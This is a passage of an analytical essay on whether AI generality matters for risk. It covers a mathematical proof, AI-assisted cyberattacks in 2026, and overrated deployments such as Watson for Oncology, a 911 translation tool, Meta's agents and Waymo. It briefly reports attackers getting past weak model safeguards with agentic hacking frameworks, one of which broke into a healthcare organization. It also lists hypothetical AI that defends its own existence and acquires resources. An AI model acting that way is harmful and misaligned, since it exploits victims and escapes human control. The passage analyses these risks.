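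The proof provides much less evidence about generality. A program that could only prove theorems might have produced the same 17 million lines, so the evidence that Claude is broad has to come from the other things it does. The proof is also not a good test of adaptability. The problem was unsolved, but proving theorems is a familiar kind of task that developers prepare their models for, and Lean can identify exactly which steps are wrong.

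The proof has also been difficult to explain. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A person who finds a proof can normally explain its main idea to a colleague.

The proof would not raise a model's score on the ten-ability test described by Hendrycks and colleagues, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) therefore advise people to judge how near AGI is by what models still do badly. They thought that closing the largest gap, lasting memory, would take a breakthrough about as big as the one behind the first reasoning models, and that ordinary engineering could probably close the others. Khoja estimated a 50 percent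 chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

This is sensible advice for predicting when a model will meet that definition, but bad advice for judging danger, because a system's weakest ability doesn't necessarily limit the harm it can do with its strongest.

Yudkowsky worries about the methods behind the proof. He expects them to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI. That is plausible for programming, where tests are quick and clear, but less certain for AI research, where experiments are slow and noisy. In Epoch AI's October test of such research, the models fell well short of a recent human method. Those were not the models behind the proof, so the question remains open. Repeating the test with stronger models would help answer it more directly than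 deciding whether those models are AGI.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that people on both sides read too much into single results. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they consider any weighting of these goals and environments into a single score arbitrary. A system designed very differently from a brain will probably have different strengths and weaknesses. They call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of people.

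Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of an image-recognition program that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that the mistake shows only a blind spot, while critics take it as proof that the program is nowhere near human intelligence, because no person would make it. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions that would look ridiculous to a being immune to them, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a language model's high score on an IQ test does not show that it has the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people.

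A system that succeeds at 98 percent of 10,000 everyday tasks still fails at 200, enough for a critic to post a new embarrassing failure every day for six months. The maker of a system that succeeds at only 2 percent of those tasks could post a new success every day for just as long. Readers who see only the posts can't tell which system is better.

People may also misjudge the cause of an obvious failure. Khoja and Hiscott describe a visual reasoning test on which the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text instead of pictures. In another case, an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse. In both cases, what looked like poor reasoning may have been mostly difficulty perceiving the puzzles.

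The argument has limits, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly acknowledge when they say that such errors prove little "on their own". Repeated failures across many unfamiliar tasks are good evidence that a system is not adaptable. Some individual weaknesses also affect many tasks. For example, an assistant that cannot store new memories will struggle with every job that depends on what happened last month.

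The proposal to drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence altogether goes further than it needs to. A system that can learn 900 of 1,000 unfamiliar jobs is very different from one that can learn nine. People need a word for that difference, even though there is no sharp line between narrow and general and any list of tasks is somewhat arbitrary.

Their view does expose a risk in waiting for AI to seem human. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that people who expect machines to act just like us before surpassing us may be caught off guard. A system could be superhuman at something dangerous but unable to count the objects in a picture.

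### Dangerous abilities without AGI

People who say that AGI is near and people who say that it is far away often share an assumption, that the serious danger begins with AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it. They list several types of AI with strategic importance and note that some could arrive before AGI or after it:

- Pandemic AI could design and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
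- Cyberwarfare AI could plan and carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as energy grids.
- Self-sustaining AI could operate indefinitely without people, acquire resources and defend its own existence.
- Recursive AI could do all the work of AI research by itself and create much more advanced systems.

They also list superintelligence and "replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Superintelligence could hardly come before AGI, because a system that greatly exceeded people in virtually every field would already match a well-educated adult.

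Pandemics and cyberattacks are the clearest cases in which an AI could be dangerous without general intelligence. A model that forgets every conversation could still design a virus in one long session, or attack a power company using notes saved by its harness. Self-sustaining AI is a less clear case. An ordinary computer worm can survive and copy itself for years without any intelligence, but a system that had to find money and electricity while people tried to stop it would need a lot of adaptability.

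People might also give up control without AGI. One comment in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that chief executives could hand many of their decisions to AI, using a different narrow system for each kind. No single system would be general, but together they could have a great deal of power over the company.

### The cyberattacks of late 2026

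The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24, describes harm that AI-assisted attacks had already caused. In it, three NCSC officials attributed the rise in attacks since September to "agentic offensive frameworks", which are harnesses that let a language model look for weaknesses in a target's computers and try to exploit them. Developers originally made these frameworks for authorized security tests, but attackers now combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

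Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that officials stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The AI frameworks are quicker and cheaper than human attackers, and search more thoroughly. One of them, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission. The harm to victims ranged from outages to intruders taking over systems. The officials thought that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly all of this harm. The frameworks are also easy to detect because they are noisy, though future ones may be stealthier.

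The attackers did not need the best models. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that many groups rely on older models with safeguards that are easy to overcome. He described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organization's software handled database queries.

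None of this shows that the models were narrow. They were language models with considerable breadth, and finding a route into an unfamiliar network may take some adaptability. But the healthcare organization suffered the same break-in whether or not the models were general, and its defenders could have fixed the flaw without knowing which they were.

The attacks support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI capabilities spread quickly, since cheap open models gave criminals the ones used here. They weaken the argument that people can choose to keep AI under human oversight, because the attackers chose not to. Narayanan and Kapoor had also said that businesses have strong reasons to keep that oversight, but criminals have less reason to. A company may hesitate to let an unreliable agent act alone because it bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes, while a criminal whose agent fails can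 just restart it.

A week later, the NCSC issued a stronger warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that it did so because two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The NCSC advised organizations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. It based this advice on the models' results in a specific test, and did not have to decide whether either was an AGI.

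### Which judgments depend on generality

Measured capabilities are enough to judge a risk when people can name the task that worries them. How quickly a hospital should install security fixes depends on how quickly attackers can find the holes. Whether a developer should restrict a model's answers about viruses depends on how much those answers would help someone make one. If a good test shows how well the model does these tasks, calling it an AGI or narrow doesn't change the risk.

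Generality matters when a judgment about risk covers tasks that nobody has named. Suppose a developer tests a model for ten dangerous skills, finds none, and declares it safe. The ten tests may cover most of the danger if the model can do only what its training prepared it for and the developer knows what that was, but they cover much less if the model can learn an eleventh skill from a manual while someone is using it.

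Forecasts about jobs also depend on how quickly AI can learn new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI takes over some tasks, people will move to others that are not yet automated. That works if people can learn the new tasks faster than AI can. If AI learned them just as quickly and cost less, workers could move only to jobs where customers want a person.

Even for these judgments, deciding whether a system is AGI is less useful than estimating how quickly it learns unfamiliar things and how much help it needs. Evaluators can measure both without teaching the system anything dangerous. For example, to find out whether a model could pick up an untested laboratory skill, they could give it the manual for an obscure but harmless procedure and compare its progress with a graduate student's.

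## Systems deployed on the strength of general ability they lacked

A company that buys an AI system often sees it do a few jobs well and decides from that what other work to give it and how closely to supervise it. The company rarely measures how fast the system learns. Overestimating the system causes harm only when the company acts on the estimate, for instance by removing the people who would have caught its mistakes.

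Suppose an insurer tries a system on routine claims and finds that it gets 2 percent wrong. The insurer then uses it for all claims, including the one in ten that are unusual, and it gets 40 percent of those wrong. Out of 10,000 claims:

Errors = (9,000 × 0.02) + (1,000 × 0.40) = 580

The insurer expected 200 errors, but the system makes 580. If staff still review every claim and catch 90 percent of the errors, only 58 get through, so the insurer can be badly wrong about the system without much harm. If it dismissed the reviewers after the trial, all 580 get through.

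### A model of delegation and checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models how a worker decides whether to rely on an AI. The worker can do a task personally, hand it to the AI without checking the result, or hand it over and check, redoing the task if the check finds an error. In the main example, success adds 8 points to the worker's payoff and failure subtracts 6. The worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Doing the task personally subtracts up to 5 points for effort, depending on the worker's efficiency, while using the AI subtracts none.

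Take an efficient worker, who spends only 1 point of effort on the task but is poor at spotting the AI's errors.

| Choice | Calculation | Value to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 | 3.5 |
| Use the AI unchecked, knowing it succeeds 65% of the time | 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 | 3.1 |
| Use the AI unchecked, believing it succeeds 70% of the time | 0.70 × 8 − 0.30 × 6 | 3.8 |

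A worker who knows that the system succeeds 65 percent of the time does the task without it and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the worker instead believes the system's rate is 70 percent, they hand the task over and don't check the result, so a five-point error in their belief lowers the task's success rate by ten points.

The same error can stop a worker from checking. In the model, checking with effort s, from 0 to 1, costs s points and detects an AI error with this probability:

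Chance of detection = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2αs)

Here α (alpha) is the worker's skill at checking. It is worth starting to check if:

2α × (1 − p) × (14 × 0.75 − c) > 1

The first term is how quickly detection rises with effort, and p is the worker's estimate of the AI's success rate, so 1 − p is the chance of an error. The last bracket is the gain from redoing a failed task, where 14 is the difference between success and failure and c is the effort of doing the task. For a worker with α = 0.2 and c = 2.5, the left side is 1.12 if p is 65 percent, so the worker checks, and 0.96 if p is 70 percent, so the worker doesn't.

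That switch has only a small effect because, even with the correct belief, this worker checks so lightly that they catch about 5.5 percent of the AI's errors, which raises the success rate from 65 to 66.4 percent. The larger loss in the model comes from efficient workers who stop doing the task themselves.

These results come from a model, not from observing a workplace. Huang and colleagues chose the numbers to make such switches visible, and a small error in belief has no effect on a worker who is far from the point of switching. They also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 completely right alone and 15 with an AI's help, but took about a third less time with the AI. The difference of two cases could easily be chance.

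The model also shows that people can rely too much on AI without overrating it. The worker with c = 2.5 gets 2 points from doing the task and 3.1 from using the AI unchecked, even though the worker knows the AI is less reliable. The employer would prefer the worker to do the task, because the employer loses more from a failure and bears less of the effort. So an employer who discovers that nobody is checking the AI's work can't conclude that the staff overrate it, since they may just be saving effort.

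People can misjudge real AI tools by much more than five points. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20 percent faster. The tools of the time made them 19 percent slower, and afterwards the programmers still believed they had saved time. In Qi and Wang's own model, people who overrate an AI cut their effort too far, so a better AI can lead to worse results over some range. People who underrate it still benefit from improvements, but more slowly.

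### Watson for Oncology

After Watson won Jeopardy!, IBM adapted the technology to advise doctors on cancer treatment. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained the product, Watson for Oncology. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the software sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid.

In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM slides from the year before described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by the company's cancer-treatment software. Much of the software's training had used invented patients, 635 for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. In one test case, it suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a man who was already bleeding severely. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that this was part of testing and that no real patient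 had received the advice.

The software's agreement with doctors varied by disease and country. S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues found in 2018 that its advice matched that of specialists at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, in 93 percent of 638 breast cancer cases. A year later Na Zhou and colleagues compared its advice with the treatment of 362 patients in China and found that the two matched in 96 percent of ovarian cancer cases but only 12 percent of stomach cancer cases. Hospital staff who had seen only the breast or ovarian results could easily have expected similar ones for stomach cancer.

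A shortage of training cases can't fully explain this pattern, because ovarian cancer had the fewest cases but the highest agreement. Differences in local practice probably explain more of it. Doctors in China treat stomach cancer partly with drugs that are not standard in the United States, and the software had learned from doctors in New York. Low agreement therefore shows that the product fit those hospitals poorly, but not that its advice was medically wrong.

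The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a separate cancer adviser built with Watson. It shelved the adviser in 2016, partly because the hospital had changed its patient record system during the project and the adviser did not work with the new one. University of Texas auditors criticized how the hospital had handled the contracts but gave no opinion on whether the software worked.

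IBM evidently expected a method that worked for quiz questions to work for cancer treatment, which helps explain why it sold the product before it had strong evidence from patients. Poor data and local differences better explain why the advice was sometimes bad. No one had to believe that Watson was an AGI, only that skill at answering questions would carry over to a field where specialists often disagree about the answer. Developers of later medical models have cited exam scores instead of a quiz win, but Gu and colleagues showed that shortcuts can inflate those scores too.

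### Emergency translation

In 2025 a 911 center serving a city of 900,000 people in Ohio introduced software that translates emergency texts. The software supported 55 languages, and its promoters said residents could now text 911 "in their native language". In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe what happened when two of them visited the center that September with colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali.

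Both colleagues had trouble using it. The software's Arabic support was meant only for Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in text messages, and it handled everyday dialect words and spellings poorly. It recognized Nepali only in the Devanagari script. Most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters, and the colleague who tried it wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Messages in non-Latin scripts got through only from phones on AT&T's network.

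The software company had given the center no data on how accurate the translations were. No human translator reviewed the translations, either at the time or afterwards. The dispatcher saw both the original message and the translation but usually couldn't read the original. The person texting saw neither the translation nor the language the software had detected, and nobody told them that a machine was translating.

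Court and colleagues blame several misconceptions, including the belief that AI has superhuman intelligence. Many members of the public may believe this, but the case study doesn't show that the center's staff did. A simpler explanation is that the staff had a list of 55 languages and no information about how well the software handled each one. Like someone who overrates a chatbot, they treated the range of tasks listed as evidence that the software did them well, but the missing test data explains the failure better than any theory about general intelligence. The city also had no AI policy that might have required such data.

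Court and colleagues visited only one center, tried a few messages in two languages and had no records of real emergencies, so they found a serious risk but no documented harm. They weren't certain what kind of model the software used. The center still used human interpreters for voice calls, about 4,000 of its 670,000 in 2024, and its staff encouraged people who texted to call if they safely could. The greater danger was that residents would stop calling. One local news report had told them they could text "instead of relying on language interpreters".

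### Meta's plan to replace staff with agents

In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives began planning to give much of employees' daily work to AI agents. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reports that they considered cutting many teams by as much as 60 percent, with layoffs in May and another round of changes in November. On the night of May 19, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November cuts. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta went ahead with the May layoffs the next day and eliminated about 8,000 jobs.

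Meta reversed a plan that depended on the agents being far more capable than they had shown, though it did not withdraw the agents themselves. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports four internal figures that Reuters obtained, each compared with the year before.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
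| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time employees spent fixing those incidents | +70% |

The agents' success at writing code did not carry over to the rest of making a product, where people have to decide what to build, fit it to everything else and make sure that it works. Anyone who looked only at the first figure would have mistakenly thought that the agents had transformed the company.

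The second figure is respectable, but it falls far short of what the plan needed. If a team loses 60 percent of its members, those who remain must each produce 2.5 times as much to maintain output. An increase of 36 percent would allow a cut of about 26 percent (1 − 1 ÷ 1.36), and even that assumes that AI caused the whole increase and that the team had no other work. The incident figures are not as bad as they look, because incidents rose about as fast as features did, so each new feature was not much riskier than before. However, each incident took about a fifth longer to fix (1.70 ÷ 1.40 = 1.21).

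Overestimating the agents was probably one cause of the plan, but not the only one. Meta told Reuters that the project's aims included cutting costs, and a company under pressure to save money may plan layoffs first and hope that the technology will justify them. Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind, but employees were in open revolt and investors were questioning Meta's spending on AI. The first two figures come from a post that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in early June, so the post can't have influenced a decision made in May. Other internal data was reportedly disappointing by May, however.

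A smaller reversal in Australia involved an error that simple arithmetic could have caught. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported. That is only about nine calls per job per working day. If a call takes ten minutes, the bot was saving roughly 333 hours a week, the work of about nine full-time employees, not 45. The bank restored the jobs within weeks. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as admitting that it "should have been more thorough".

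People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bank's union disputed that calls had fallen. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the union also accused the bank of using AI "as a cover for slashing secure jobs". If the union was right, the bank had not overrated its bot, and the case was closer to AI washing.

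In June 2026, Ford put 350 experienced engineers back on quality control after its automated systems disappointed it. Companies seldom say what they had believed about such systems, but *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a Ford vice president, Charles Poon, as saying that the company "mistakenly" thought it would get a high-quality product by "just introducing artificial intelligence" and feeding in the design requirements. Poon was describing overconfidence in AI at one task, which can do as much damage as believing that AI can do everything.

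### Waymo

Unlike a company that gives one assistant every kind of work, the driverless taxi company Waymo uses software that only drives, limits it to areas the company has chosen, and measures how often it crashes. According to Fortune, Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The result depends partly on which drivers Waymo counted as comparable, but that choice probably doesn't account for so large a difference.

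On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, a freeway south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

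Waymo already knew about the problem. Its cars had driven into construction zones on May 18, and the department had imposed restrictions then too. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop it from happening again.

The crash figure is consistent with the freeway ban. Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they added nothing to its count of injury crashes. That count can't reveal this danger until a car hits somebody. An average over all miles is also weak evidence about safety on freeways, and even weaker evidence about safety on freeways with workers on them.

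Testing a system within a defined domain supports conclusions about conditions that were common in the tests. "Freeway driving" sounds like a single task, but it includes closures, police maneuvers and wrecks that a car may meet once in many thousands of miles. A human driver who has never seen a certain kind of closure still understands that there may be people on foot behind the cones. Even a narrow system needs some ability to adapt if its domain is as varied as a public road.

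The narrow domain made the problem much easier to contain. The department could close the freeways to Waymo and leave open the city streets, where its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. If a general-purpose AI office assistant makes a serious mistake in a contract, its owner can stop using it for contracts but may not know which other tasks the same weakness affects.

### Trials, stages and checks

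Buyers can avoid much of this by testing a system on their own work before relying on it. The 911 center could have asked local Arabic and Nepali speakers to judge the system's translations of old messages, with names removed. They would have noticed the problems with dialect and script within an afternoon.

A trial of typical cases isn't enough. If 1 percent of a buyer's cases are of some unusual kind, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them (0.99^100). The buyer should therefore deliberately add unusual cases, including those that experienced staff remember as difficult. Even a system that makes no errors in 100 cases could have an error rate of about 3 percent, which may be acceptable for sorting mail but not for choosing cancer drugs.

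Releasing the system in stages limits the damage from whatever the trial missed. Meta had planned its changes in two rounds, so it could call off the second, but its first round of layoffs came before it had good evidence about the agents. Meta would have been safer letting the agents work alongside full teams for several months and then counting finished features instead of code. The Commonwealth Bank could have kept the 45 jobs while it watched the number of calls. Each stage should also test the system under new conditions, because a second month of the same routine work reveals little about how it handles anything else.

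People have to keep checking the work in the meantime, and somebody has to make sure the checks are real. A reviewer who approves everything costs as much as one who reads carefully, but managers can tell them apart by slipping in known errors and counting how many each reviewer catches. In Huang and colleagues' model, an employer can also pay for checking directly. A bonus of 0.2 points per unit of effort is enough to make the worker with the mistaken 70 percent belief start checking again, since 0.96 + 0.2 is more than 1. The employer has to be able to observe the effort, though, or people will claim the bonus without doing the work.

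Court and colleagues suggest an easier way to check translations, by showing both sides the translated message and the detected language. Few dispatchers know any Nepali, but many people who text 911 in Nepali know enough English to notice a bad mistake. Court and colleagues also want the user to be able to switch to a human interpreter at any point.

The seller should also state the system's operating range specifically enough for the buyer to act on it. "Supports Arabic" is too vague. If the seller had written "Translates Modern Standard Arabic; not tested on dialects", the center would have known when to bring in an interpreter. For Watson for Oncology, a useful statement would have listed the cancers and countries in which specialists had compared its advice with their own. Such a statement is harder to write for a general assistant, because nobody can list everything it might do. The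 seller can still list the tested uses, and the buyer can treat any other use as a trial.

### The cost of waiting

These precautions take time, and people may suffer in the meantime if the system would have helped them. Suppose a hospital is considering a system that will prevent 10 serious errors a month if it works as hoped and cause 30 a month if it doesn't. The hospital can start now or spend two months testing it on past cases, which would settle the question. If p is the chance that the system works, the expected number of errors prevented over a year is:

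Start now: 12 × [10p − 30(1 − p)]

Test first: 10 × 10p

If p is 80 percent, starting now prevents 24 errors and testing first prevents 80. If p is 98 percent, starting now prevents about 110 and testing first prevents 98, about 12 fewer. The two options prevent the same number of errors when p is about 95 percent. These figures apply to a hospital that starts now and never notices the harm. If it would notice within a few weeks and stop, starting now becomes more attractive, which is another reason to keep checking for harm.

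The Waymo figures show that delaying deployment can lead to many more injury crashes. If the 82 percent figure is right, Waymo's cars would have had 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had. A city that kept the cars out for another year of testing would have had the other 82 as well, in return for whatever the testing found. This argument applies only to driving like that in Waymo's data. Using it to return the cars to freeways would repeat the original mistake, because the average doesn't show how they behave around construction crews.

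The system also has to be compared with what people would have without it. Court and colleagues object to comparing machine translation with no translation, because the law entitles callers to language assistance and the center already had interpreters. They are right about people who can make a voice call. But someone hiding from an intruder may be unable to speak, and if no interpreter is available to translate texts, a rough translation that gets the address right could save them. The center could serve such people sooner by releasing each language once local speakers had tested it, instead of waiting for all 55 to be ready.
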